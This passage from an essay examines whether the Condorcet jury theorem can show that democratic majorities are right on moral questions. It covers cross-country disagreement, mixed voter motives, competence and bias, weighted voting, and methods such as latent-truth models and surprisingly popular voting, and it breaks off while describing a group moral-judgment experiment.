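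The objection Schamberger finds most serious is that the same moral facts may require different laws in different places. Lying is usually wrong but can be right if it saves a life. Similarly, a country with many devout citizens may be right to give its churches more public money than a secular country does, and legalizing same-sex marriage may do more harm than good where it would provoke a dangerous backlash. Schamberger agrees that circumstances matter but doubts that they explain much of the disagreement. Utilitarians have every reason to consider circumstances, because they judge a law by how far it satisfies everyone's preferences and interests. Yet they rarely recommend legal abortion for one country and a ban for another, because the interests of the people directly affected usually outweigh everyone else's.

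He also imagines that the members of the British parliament and the US Congress exchange seats for some years, after living in their new countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British politicians to spend more on health care in America and to shorten most prison sentences, even though American circumstances have stayed the same. This is only a conjecture, but it seems plausible, and it suggests that the disagreement comes from the politicians' upbringing.

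Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on every detail of a situation. Schamberger concedes that a realist who takes this view might escape his argument. But if Goodin and Spiekermann adopted it, they would have to give up their claim that the theorem works with a broad range of moral theories.

Another version of the objection is that if most people accept a law, that is itself a reason to adopt it, and that what people accept varies between countries. Schamberger replies that this reason may decide between two reasonable laws but cannot make an unjust law just. If one country permits euthanasia and another punishes it, he thinks one of them has a bad law.

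Democracies are also fairly young, and perhaps they are gradually converging on the correct answers. When Schamberger wrote, the number of countries with same-sex marriage was growing, and no parliament had reversed its own decision to introduce it. He replies that economic and social policy shows little sign of convergence and swings back and forth as governments change. Convergence also wouldn't prove that the decisions were correct. Many Western countries restricted immigration and asylum at about the same time, and he doubts that they were right to do so. His evidence is that most political philosophers would presumably disapprove, which is odd here because he is trusting the majority of one group over the majorities of several others.

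Finally, a defender of democracy could claim only that democracies are right more often than dictatorships, and point out that democracies disagree less among themselves than dictatorships do. Schamberger accepts that they disagree less but thinks the remaining disagreement undermines even this weaker claim. That seems too strong. When two democracies disagree, at least one is wrong, but democracies may still be wrong less often than dictatorships.

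### Reliable electorates that disagree

Schamberger does not consider the simpler reply of rejecting step 2. That step relies on a theorem that implies a very large group is almost certain to be right. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's competence-sensitive version, such a group is only as reliable as its shared circumstances allow, so two electorates can both be fairly reliable and still disagree often.

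Suppose that every moral question has one correct answer, which is the same everywhere. In each of two countries, schools, churches and newspapers point most people towards that answer on seven questions in ten, so each country's large electorate is right with probability 0.7. If the circumstances of the two countries are independent, both electorates are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore disagree with probability 0.42. Ten such countries would all agree on fewer than 3 questions in 100.

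If each electorate is right with probability *q*, two of them disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 2 percent when *q* is 0.99, 18 percent when it is 0.9, 48 percent when it is 0.6, and 50 percent when each electorate does no better than chance. Frequent disagreement is therefore strong evidence against the view that majorities are almost infallible, but much weaker evidence that they are no better than chance.

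This reply lets a realist keep some confidence in majorities. It also gives countries a reason to learn from one another. If eleven countries decide the same question independently, and each has a 0.7 probability of being right, there is about a 92 percent chance that most of them will be right.

But the realist has to give up the near-certainty that made the theorem attractive. A majority of millions no longer settles a moral question, because millions in another country may have voted the other way. The figure of 0.7 is also an assumption. Two electorates that were each right only 30 percent of the time would also disagree 42 percent of the time, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether circumstances usually help people or mislead them. Anyone who uses this reply needs some other reason to think that circumstances usually lead people towards the moral facts.

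### Voters who answer different questions

Schamberger's critics might also say that his picture of politicians is too idealistic. They could argue that most politicians want to win the next election, so they follow their voters' values instead of looking for moral facts, and laws differ because voters do. He answers that such a politician may be voting against their own judgment of what is correct, which violates the theorem's assumption of good faith. Or they may sincerely believe that what is correct depends on the community's norms (conventionalism) or on the majority's values (majoritarianism).

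On these theories, disagreement between countries is no longer a problem, because each country can be right by its own standard. Legislators can also be competent more easily, because they spend much of their time discussing their community's values and regularly learn from opinion polls what most people want. But Schamberger argues that too few of them vote on the basis of what their community values or wants. Some vote for what prevailing norms recommend, and others for what they think the majority prefers, while many vote for what they believe is in the national interest, follow their conscience, or support their party.

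The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem in 1994. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) describes his example, in which voters choose between two options, A and B. Option A is in the interest of 40 percent of them, and B is in the interest of the other 60 percent. In both groups, 80 percent believe that B serves the common good. Everyone who would benefit from A votes for their own interest, and everyone who would benefit from B votes for what they believe is the common good. Out of 100 people, the votes are as follows:

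| Number of voters | Option in their interest | Option they think serves the common good | Their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | A | A |
| 32 | A | B | A |
| 12 | B | A | A |
| 48 | B | B | B |

Option A wins by 52 votes to 48. B would have won by 60 to 40 if everyone had voted for their own interest, and by 80 to 20 if everyone had voted for the common good. So one can't tell from the result what is in most people's interest or what most people think is right.

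Wolff's result depends on a very uneven distribution of motives, since all the selfish voters are on one side. If one sixth of those who would benefit from B also voted for their own interest, the vote would be tied, and if more did so, B would win. Futility Closet grants that the example may be unlikely. The example shows that mixed motives can produce such a result, but not how often they do. A formal model in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) supports a similar conclusion. In some circumstances one option is better for everyone, and in others the voters' interests conflict. Odora identifies conditions under which the probability of a correct majority does not tend to 1.

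Schamberger concludes that if conventionalism or majoritarianism is true, we can't expect legislators to be both competent and sincere. He grants that legislators who follow their conscience may happen to vote as the community's norms recommend, but thinks this is probably rare. With only two options, it is unlikely to be rare, because even someone whose motives have nothing to do with the norms will vote in line with them about half the time. Legislators who follow their conscience will probably do so more often, because the community helped to form that conscience.

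Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators try to follow the prevailing norms and succeed 70 percent of the time, while the other 60 vote from unrelated motives and match the norms half the time. Their average competence is 0.58, which is enough for the theorem if their votes are independent. But if the 60 belong to one party and always vote together, that party decides every question. Mixed motives are thus most damaging when many people share an irrelevant motive, or when people's motives line up with their interests, as in Wolff's example. In a footnote, Schamberger adds that mixed motives are a problem for realism too, since legislators who follow the polls are not looking for moral facts.

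Conventionalism and majoritarianism also leave little room for moral criticism. On these views, if a community's norms condemn same-sex marriage, a ban is correct there, and even a foreigner whose own community approves of such marriages has to agree. A critic can object only that a law no longer matches what the community thinks. As Schamberger observes, this isn't what people usually mean when they call a law unjust. These views also make the theorem less interesting, because a majority that reliably identified the prevailing norms would give a reformer no reason to think those norms were good.

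### A separate truth for each voter

Some theorists accept that each voter answers a different question and build a jury theorem on that basis. *What Should the Voter Know* discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's proposal that voters should ask which of two candidates would produce better results from their own point of view. If everyone knows the answer and votes accordingly, the candidate who is better for most people wins. Nicholas Miller (1986) and Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016) considered voters who are only more likely than not to know the answer.

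Let *m* be the share of people for whom option B really is better, and let *p* be the probability that each person correctly identifies the option that is better for them. The expected share of votes for B is

*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*).

The first term is the share of people who benefit from B and know it, and the second is the share who benefit from the other option but vote for B by mistake. If *m* and *p* are both 0.6, the expected share voting for B is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. This is above one half, so a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose B. But the margin is only two percentage points, compared with ten when everyone has competence 0.6 and is looking for the same answer. To be right 99 times in 100, the group needs more than 3,000 members instead of fewer than 150.

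The theorem also requires people on both sides to be about equally good at recognizing their interests. Suppose that 60 percent of voters would benefit from B and recognize this with probability 0.6, while the other 40 percent would benefit from A and recognize it with probability 0.9. Option A then gets, on average, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 of the votes. Every voter does better than chance at recognizing their interests, yet a large electorate will almost certainly choose the option that is worse for most people. This could easily happen with a tax that an industry understands well and the general public does not.

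Even when the theorem works, it identifies the option that is better for most people, which need not be the best one for the group. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes a pub whose customers vote on whether to show football or golf, charge an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and allow smoking. One third of the customers desperately want to see the football, another third strongly oppose the fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds slightly prefer the opposite option and win the vote. Each group wins the two votes it hardly cares about and loses the one that matters to it, and in the end nobody comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same concern about counting how many people benefit but not how much. It mentions a 2016 theorem by Pivato that can use the sum of everyone's benefits as the standard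 instead.

Whether an option is better for most people also depends on who is voting. In 2006, about 53 percent of voters in the city of Stockholm supported a permanent congestion tax. Several surrounding municipalities, whose residents often drove into the city, held their own referendums, in which about 60 percent opposed it. According to Berndt Rasmussen, the combined vote would have been about 52.5 percent against the tax. Even if everyone had judged their own interests correctly, adding the suburbs would have changed the correct answer. A realist who asks whether the tax is fair to commuters expects the correct answer to be the same for both electorates.

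A vote about one's own interest expresses a judgment, but not a moral one. The theorem can also apply to moral judgments if what is right for each person depends on that person's own values. A correct majority would then show which option fits the values of most voters, as majoritarians want, but it would not show whether those values are good. Suppose that a law would take the land of one tenth of the population and divide it among the rest. If everyone votes for their own interest and judges it correctly, nine people in ten will support the law and it will be better for most people, but nobody will have voted on whether taking the land is wrong.

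## Are people better than chance on moral questions?

If the same people voted on whether taking the land is wrong, the theorem would support their verdict only if they were, on average, more likely than not to judge such questions correctly. But nine tenths of them would gain from judging it permissible even if it is wrong.

In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*, Goodin and Spiekermann regard better-than-chance competence as a modest requirement. Like Condorcet, they assume that completely ignorant people would still be right half the time. Anyone who takes an interest, or happens to learn something relevant, should do slightly better. They therefore find it hard to see how people in general could do worse than chance.

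Voters know little about politics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they do no better than chance on moral questions. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, cites a finding that fewer than a quarter of Britons can name their member of parliament. But Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, points out that parents also do poorly when pollsters quiz them about raising healthy children, and it is not absurd to think they make good decisions anyway. Someone who can't name a single politician may still know that it is wrong to imprison people without trial.

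A more serious difficulty is that people don't vote on the easiest moral questions, such as whether murder is wrong. Goodin and Estlund observe that people put an issue to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. If people have competence 0.99 on ninety uncontroversial moral questions and 0.45 on ten contested ones, their average competence is about 0.94. But if they vote only on the contested questions, a large electorate of independent voters will get nearly all of them wrong.

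### Ignorance and bias

Estlund argues that a person can "easily" be "dumber than a coin flip", because people's opinions form systems and a bad system produces the same kind of mistake repeatedly. A racist, for example, is likely to be wrong in the same direction about housing, schools and the police. Estlund also considers the US Congress. If Democrats and Republicans always vote against each other on some range of issues, and one party is right 60 percent of the time, the other is right only 40 percent. Since either party could be the worse one, it is not far-fetched that the average member could be worse than chance too. The philosopher Gerald Gaus had also objected, in 1997, to the assumption that voters are better than chance.

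Ignorance alone does little harm in a large electorate. If 98 percent of a million independent voters guess, and the other 2 percent have competence 0.9, the average competence is 0.508 and the majority is practically certain to be right. The guesses split almost evenly, so the informed few decide the result. Theorists call this the miracle of aggregation. But even a slight bias can push average competence below one half. If it lowers the competence of the 98 percent from 0.5 to 0.49, the average falls to 0.498 and the majority is almost certainly wrong. Mulligan rejects the miracle of aggregation because real voters' errors are systematic.

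This matters especially for moral questions, because few people guess at them. Many voters have no leaning on interest rates, but most had feelings about euthanasia or the punishment of criminals before they heard any arguments. Their competence on such questions is therefore probably further from one half, whether above or below it.

An electorate may also contain both biased and perceptive voters. If 80 percent have competence 0.45 and 20 percent have competence 0.7, the average is exactly 0.50. The table shows the effect of slightly changing these proportions, assuming everyone votes independently.

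| Share of voters at 0.45 | Share at 0.7 | Average competence | Chance of a correct majority, 10,000 voters | Chance of a correct majority, 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.5125 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 79% | 21% | 0.5025 | 0.7 | above 0.999 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.5000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 81% | 19% | 0.4975 | 0.3 | below 0.001 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.4875 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

Among a million voters, reducing the share who are biased from 81 percent to 79 percent changes the result of the vote from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. No survey could measure people's moral competence precisely enough to tell these two electorates apart.

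A majority vote can be more likely wrong than right even when most voters are better than chance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has written that modern versions of the theorem require only that the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by competence, be better than chance. Mulligan gives a counterexample. In a group of three with competences 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, the median is 0.6, but the majority is right only 47 percent of the time. The same can happen in a large electorate. If 51 percent of voters have competence 0.55 and a strongly prejudiced 49 percent have competence 0.3, the average competence is about 0.43, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

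On some questions, unbiased but ignorant people may be right less than half the time. Estlund uses the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked whether the animal is an elephant, each should say no, because what he feels fits many other animals. Similarly, people who don't know whether eight years is the just sentence for a certain crime will sensibly say no, and when eight years is just, most of them will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such people can still be right more often than not overall, since a very specific answer is seldom correct.

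### Self-interest and a wide franchise

Estlund often asks students whether most people vote selfishly or for the common good. The overwhelming majority say that most people vote selfishly but they themselves vote for the common good. Estlund doesn't think they are lying, and reports that empirical studies have struggled to confirm that voters mostly pursue their own interests. But voters who sincerely aim at justice can still misjudge it in their own favor. For example, a landlord may honestly believe that rent controls are unjust, while a tenant honestly believes they are just.

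Goodin and Spiekermann accept that prejudice lowers competence, but hope that democracy limits the damage by giving every adult a vote. The more varied the voters are, the more likely their prejudices are to offset one another. A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that a law wrongs one group and benefits everyone else. Those who benefit have competence 0.4 in judging it, and those whom it wrongs have competence 0.8. If only the beneficiaries vote, a large electorate will almost certainly uphold the law. If everyone votes, and the wronged group makes up a share *s* of the electorate, the average competence is

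0.4(1 − *s*) + 0.8*s* = 0.4 + 0.4*s*,

which exceeds one half only if *s* is greater than one quarter. With these numbers, a wide franchise protects women, who are about half of the population, but not an ethnic minority of 10 percent. It also does nothing about a prejudice that all groups share, such as contempt for foreigners, because the new voters will have it too.

### Majorities that were wrong

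Slavery and the exclusion of women from politics had wide support for centuries, which suggests that people can be much worse than chance on grave moral questions. This support is strong evidence about the competence of the people who benefited from these wrongs, but weaker evidence about what everyone together would have decided, because many of the people affected could not vote. Enslaved people in the American South could not vote on slavery. In Switzerland, about two thirds of the men who voted in a 1959 referendum refused to give women the vote in national elections. If as many women as men had voted, the proposal would have needed the support of slightly more than two thirds of the women to pass. It might have had that support, though some Swiss women campaigned against it.

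Still, full electorates have made grave mistakes. In 1964, about 65 percent of California's voters approved a constitutional amendment that protected owners who refused to sell or rent homes to people because of their race. Black Californians could vote, but they were far too few to defeat it. The courts later struck it down. Even where every adult votes, a decision may wrong those who have no say in it, including foreigners, children, animals and people not yet born. Giving them the vote is politically unlikely in some cases and impossible in others.

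We can't estimate people's average competence from such cases, because historians and philosophers single them out as errors. An electorate that was right on nine moral questions in ten would still make many shameful decisions over two centuries. But the cases do refute the idea that people can hardly do worse than chance.

The case against slavery doesn't rest on how many people now condemn it, so calling these majorities wrong is more than preferring today's majority to an earlier one. Slavery's defenders relied on falsehoods about the people they enslaved, which they had an obvious motive to believe.

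### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that affects very many victims and involves much of society. Williams assumes moral realism.

One of the two arguments is inductive. Almost every past society had large moral blind spots, and its members were usually confident of their values. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Like the Romans, people today know how much moral progress their societies have made, but not how much remains.

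The other argument is that many small risks add up to a large one. A society might be catastrophically wrong about abortion, farm animals, prisons, poverty abroad or the distant future. Someone who is 95 percent confident that each of fifteen practices is not a catastrophe should be only about 46 percent confident that none of them is, since 0.95 to the fifteenth power is about 0.46. This assumes that the risks are independent. Williams regards the figure as conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude one another, as when punishments may be either too harsh or too lenient. If all fifteen excluded one another, the chance of having made none of them would be only 25 percent. But if a single blind spot caused several of them, they would tend to occur together, and the chance of having made none would be higher than 46 percent.

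This second argument is compatible with high competence. A society that is right about fourteen practices out of fifteen does far better than chance but may still be doing something dreadful. The inductive argument is more troubling for the jury theorem, because it suggests that whole societies regularly get certain kinds of question wrong. Many of Williams's historical examples concern who deserves protection, such as slaves, foreigners or people of another religion. The treatment of animals may be a question of the same kind, so people's good record on, say, theft or promise-breaking is little evidence that they would vote correctly on it.

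A defender of majorities can reply that people have also corrected many of these mistakes. In 1971, the Swiss electorate, still all male, reversed its decision of twelve years earlier, with about two thirds of voters supporting votes for women. If moral opinion merely drifted, one would expect countries to reintroduce slavery about as often as they abolished it. Williams accepts that there has been progress and that some generation may eventually get everything right. But Williams thinks it naive to assume that today's adults are that generation, because the parents of such a generation would probably have got nearly everything right, and the parents of today's adults did not.

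Moral progress shows that people's competence has risen, but it may still be below one half. If average competence on a question rises from 0.3 to 0.45, a large electorate will still decide it wrongly. A later rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would then lead it to decide correctly. Decades of moral improvement may therefore not change the results of votes, and a sudden reversal may reflect only a small change in people's judgment.

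People also dispute what counts as moral progress. *Reply to Comments* responds to critics of the book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Some of these critics say that any theory of moral progress must presuppose a moral theory, and others doubt that the trend towards including more people is really progress. The first objection matters here because anyone who measures progress by how closely past opinions resemble today's will find progress whichever way opinion has moved. To count the abolition of slavery as evidence of competence, one needs a reason to think slavery was wrong besides the fact that people now think so. There are such reasons, but on questions that still divide people, each side will call its own victories progress.

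### More votes for better judges?

If some people judge moral questions better than others, perhaps their votes should count for more. Mulligan illustrates the mathematics with a patient who must choose between two treatments and consults four interns with competence 0.6 and a specialist with competence 0.75. If each doctor has one vote, the majority is right 73.4 percent of the time, so the patient would do better to follow the specialist alone. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with the specialist, which gives the right answer 76.3 percent of the time.

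The general rule weights each vote by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that these weights give the greatest chance of a correct decision if voters are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The reason is that each vote multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1.5 for an intern and 3 for the specialist. Three interns together multiply the odds by about 3.4, less than the 4.5 of the specialist and the remaining intern. Four interns multiply them by about 5.1, which outweighs the specialist's 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can simply add up the weights on each side. Mulligan traces the result to work from the early 1980s, including *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* by Grofman, Owen and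 Feld.

A voter with competence one half gets no weight under this rule, and a voter below one half gets negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. Mulligan infers that incompetent electorates are no problem in theory, because a planner could do the opposite of what they choose. But the planner would have to know that the voters are worse than chance, and moral judges, unlike doctors, have no agreed record that would show this.

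John Stuart Mill proposed a rougher system in *Considerations on Representative Government*, in which everyone would have at least one vote and more educated people would have extra votes. According to Estlund, Mill cared less about putting the educated in charge than about stopping the largest and least educated class from imposing its will without having to persuade anyone. In the electorate from the table, with 80 percent at 0.45 and 20 percent at 0.7, giving each member of the more competent group a second vote would raise the average competence per vote from 0.50 to about 0.53. A large electorate would then almost always be right. Mulligan sees Mill's proposal as a forerunner of the log-odds rule, but admits having no idea whether such a system would work better than equal votes in practice.

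Estlund grants that a good education helps people to rule more wisely, but denies that the educated must therefore be wiser rulers than others. His demographic objection is that the people who receive an education may also be more likely to have some bias that outweighs its benefits. Suppose that 20 percent of voters are educated but share a class prejudice that lowers their competence to 0.45, while the other 80 percent have competence 0.52. With equal votes, the average is 0.506, and a very large electorate will almost always be right. Giving each educated person two votes lowers the average to about 0.497, so the same electorate will almost always be wrong.

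An obvious remedy is to give the extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the whole population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that this sample may still contain too many racists or sexists, which nobody could realistically test for, or have some harmful feature that nobody has thought of. He doesn't claim to know that it does, but he thinks the objection succeeds if reasonable people could suspect this, because a system that gives some people power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people can accept. Critics who ask only which system makes fewer mistakes will find this unconvincing, since a suspicion that may be false doesn't show that equal votes are more accurate.

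The suspicion has some historical support. Literacy tests in the American South kept many poor Black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965. Literacy helps voters, but the tests also excluded people with direct experience of one of the country's worst injustices.

Estlund applies the same standard, with less confidence, to claims on behalf of the wronged. Victims of injustice may understand it better than others do, but it may also have damaged their judgment in other ways. In the model of the wide franchise, the wronged group had a competence of 0.8. If its competence were only 0.6, the group would have to make up more than half of the electorate, rather than more than a quarter, for the majority to be reliable.

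## Can the votes themselves show whether a crowd is reliable?

All these figures for voters' competence are assumptions, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check their votes against. Several theorists have therefore tried to estimate competence from the votes alone.

### Working backwards from a result

Goodin and Estlund apply the jury theorem in reverse, reasoning from the vote split back to the voters' competence. If each of many independent voters has competence 0.6, about 60 percent of them will choose the correct answer. So if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, either the majority is right and competence is about 0.6, or the minority is right and competence is about 0.4. Goodin and Estlund don't claim that the vote shows which, but they think it is easier to choose between two definite values than to decide whether people in general are better than chance.

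Their approach also takes the size of the majority into account. In the standard theorem, if the voters in a huge electorate are better than chance, a majority of 51 percent is practically as certain to be right as one of 70 percent. Goodin and Estlund find this counterintuitive. They suggest that people who are charitable towards their fellow citizens will trust a majority of 70 percent, because if it were wrong, voters would be right only 30 percent of the time, which these people find incredible. They will trust a majority of 50.1 percent less, because a competence of 0.499 is almost as credible as one of 0.501.

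Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a person's confidence, shows that all of this trust comes from the charity and none from the vote. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 voters choose option A, and that A and B seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand. The rule gives

P(0.6 | vote) / P(0.4 | vote) = P(0.6) / P(0.4) × P(vote | 0.6) / P(vote | 0.4).

If competence is 0.6, this result is fairly likely when A is correct and extremely unlikely when B is. If competence is 0.4, the two probabilities are swapped. The last fraction is therefore 1, so someone who thought 0.6 three times as probable as 0.4 before the vote should still think so afterwards.

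A landslide can't show whether a crowd is reliable either. The table compares an optimist and a pessimist who are both unsure how competent a very large electorate is. Each person's expectations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centered on 0.55 for the optimist and 0.45 for the pessimist.

| Result of the vote | Chance that the majority is right, for the optimist | Chance that the majority is right, for the pessimist |
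|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 52% | 48% |
| 60 to 40 | 73% | 27% |
| 70 to 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 90 to 10 | 98% | 2% |

As the majority grows, someone who trusts the voters and someone who is suspicious of them both become more sure, but of opposite conclusions. Goodin and Estlund accept this, and say that people with good grounds for suspicion should be more suspicious of large majorities than of small ones.

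The result does favor one value if a person already has a view about the answer. Someone who was 90 percent sure that A was correct should multiply by nine the odds that the value is 0.6 rather than 0.4 after seeing A win. But the evidence then comes from that person's own moral judgment, and an opponent who was 90 percent sure of B should divide the same odds by nine.

Even narrowing the voters' accuracy to two values requires assuming that they vote independently. If 20 percent of voters obey a party and the other 80 percent split evenly, the result is also 60 to 40, although the 80 percent may all have been guessing. Goodin and Estlund give two cases in which the result should arouse suspicion. In one, an electorate that is 90 percent white and 10 percent Black splits 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. Before concluding that voters were 90 percent accurate, one would want to check whether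 they simply voted by race, for example by looking at the results in each district. In the other, about 98 percent of votes in the US Senate favored the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized President Johnson to use force in Vietnam. Goodin and Estlund find it equally incredible that politicians are right 98 percent of the time or 2 percent of the time on any subject. They conclude that the senators all relied on the same biased source, Johnson's fabrications.

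These cases stand out because the numbers are extreme or closely match a known division. A common cause that moves a modest share of voters doesn't produce such a noticeable pattern. In the earlier example, voters had competence 0.6 when their shared circumstances were helpful and 0.4 when they were misleading. A large electorate would split about 60 to 40 in both cases.

### Patterns of agreement

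When the same people judge many questions, their answers also show who tends to agree with whom. Latent-truth models use these patterns to estimate how accurate each person is, treating the correct answers as hidden, or latent. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known model in 1979, for cases where several doctors had assessed the same patients and disagreed. The calculation starts with a guess at each person's accuracy. It uses these guesses to calculate the probability of each possible answer to every question, giving more weight to people with higher estimated accuracy. It then re-estimates each person's accuracy from how often they gave the more probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

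Suppose three raters judge many acts as permissible or wrong, and each pair agrees on 68 percent of them. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and they err independently, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If all three raters have the same accuracy *a*, then *a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.68, so *a* is either 0.8 or 0.2. Establishing that their accuracies are the same requires the third rater. With only two, one might always be right and the other right 68 percent of the time, but that can't be true of all three pairs at once.

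Nothing else in the data can show whether each rater's accuracy is 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8, all three raters agree with probability 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52, and each is the lone dissenter with probability 0.16. The probabilities are the same at 0.2. If every correct answer were reversed, every accurate judgment would become a mistake but the votes would stay the same, so adding raters or questions would not help.

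When raters give factual labels, such as the ones AI developers collect for photographs, anyone can test whether the raters are reliable by checking a few answers. For moral judgments, one could add questions whose answers hardly anyone disputes, such as whether slavery is wrong. This would show whether the raters do better than chance on those questions, but not whether they do so on the contested ones that come to a vote.

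The model also assumes that, given the correct answer, one rater's error carries no information about another's. When raters' errors share a common cause, the model's estimates can track that cause instead of the truth. Suppose five people judge a long series of moral questions. Three belong to the same church and follow its teaching 90 percent of the time, and the teaching is right half the time. The other two judge for themselves and are right 70 percent of the time. Any two church members agree far more often than any other pair, so with enough questions the model estimates the church members' accuracy at about 90 percent and that of the other two at about 50 percent. It then gives almost no weight to the only people who are better than chance, and its verdicts are right half the time.

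### Measuring voters without an answer key

Mulligan proposes using a method of this kind to weight citizens' votes. Eyal Baharad and colleagues developed it in 2011 and 2012 and called it Q. It starts with a record of how each person voted in past elections, then alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the voters' competence, as in Dawid and Skene's model. The idea is that someone who voted alone against 120 million others was probably wrong, while someone on the losing side of a near tie may well have been right. The electoral authorities would have to store everybody's votes to use Q, and Mulligan concedes that the ballot would then no longer be perfectly secret.

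Mulligan illustrates Q by simulating eleven elections with seven imaginary voters. Starting from a guess of 0.6 for everybody, Q estimates competences of 0.36 and 0.18 for the two voters whose true competence is 0.25; 0.45 and 0.63 for the two at 0.5; 0.72 and 0.81 for the two at 0.75; and 0.99 for the one at 0.9. These estimates are fairly close to the true values. The majority is right in only six of the elections, but weighting the votes based on these estimates gives the correct answer in all eleven.

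The estimates are also almost exactly the share of elections in which each voter agreed with the seventh, who was right every time. If the seventh voter had been wrong every time and the votes had been the same, Q would have produced the same estimates, and the worst judge in the group would have had the most weight. The starting guess matters too, although Mulligan says that it has almost no effect and shows that a somewhat different set of guesses leads to the same estimates. Because the two solutions mirror each other, a starting guess of 0.4 for everybody would lead to the opposite estimates and to the wrong answer in every election.

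Mulligan excludes the mirror image by assuming that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. He calls this a weak assumption and says that without it there is no hope of good political decisions. But if all voters are equally competent, it is equivalent to assuming that each is better than chance. If their competence differs, it requires the average of their log-odds weights to be positive, which in most electorates is about as demanding as an average competence above one half. Q can therefore help identify which voters are more competent, but only if one already assumes roughly what the jury theorem assumes.

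Mulligan reports testing Q only on simulated votes, which the computer draws independently, but real votes are not independent. He excludes dictatorships such as North Korea, where fear or brainwashing makes everyone vote alike, yet a church or party can have a similar, milder effect in a democracy. He says that only real-world trials could show whether his system works better than equal votes. To judge such a trial on moral questions, however, people would already need to know the right answers, and Q is meant to replace that knowledge.

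### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A different method can select the minority's answer after a single vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer. They select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The majority often says yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this usually expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 65 percent answer yes and predict that 80 percent will, while 35 percent answer no and predict that 70 percent will answer yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5 percent. Only 65 percent answered yes, so "no" is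 more popular than predicted, or "surprisingly popular", and it is correct.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the reasoning behind the rule for two possible states of the world, and it doesn't require most people to be right. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 percent would say yes if it were not. People who know these two figures, but not which applies, will predict a share in between. The actual share will exceed their average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital and fall below it if it is not.

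The rule requires less competence than the jury theorem but more knowledge of other people. Voters must answer honestly and have a good idea of how opinion would divide if each answer were correct. This is plausible for geography, because people have come across both capitals and large cities that are not capitals, and know which ones others mix up. For a moral question, voters would need to know how many people would approve of eating meat if it were permissible, and how many would if it were wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could learn this without already knowing which moral opinions are correct.

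According to MIT, the researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and estimates of art prices. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote, and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. But researchers could check the answers in all four areas, and none of the questions was moral. Prelec and colleagues also recommend the rule for one-off questions, such as the merit of a work of art or a legal dispute, whose answers may be impossible to check.

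In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups, and this could also be true of moral questions. Suppose that in a slave-owning society 80 percent of people defend slavery and predict that 95 percent will do so, while 20 percent oppose it and predict that 90 percent will defend it. On average, people predict that 6 percent will oppose slavery, but 20 percent do, so the rule selects the opponents' view. But the same numbers could describe a society in which 80 percent support equal rights and 20 percent secretly want to abolish them, and the rule would then select the bigots' view. People often conceal unpopular moral opinions, as the surveys on affirmative action and immigration suggest, so an opinion may be surprisingly popular just because its supporters have hidden it.

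### Groups that discuss moral dilemmas

Psychologists have also compared the moral judgments people make alone with those they reach together. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 143 people in 31 groups, mostly of four or five. Participants read stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist ignores evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Other stories were sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save several. Participants rated each decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable), first alone, then as a group after a discussion of up to three minutes, and finally alone again.

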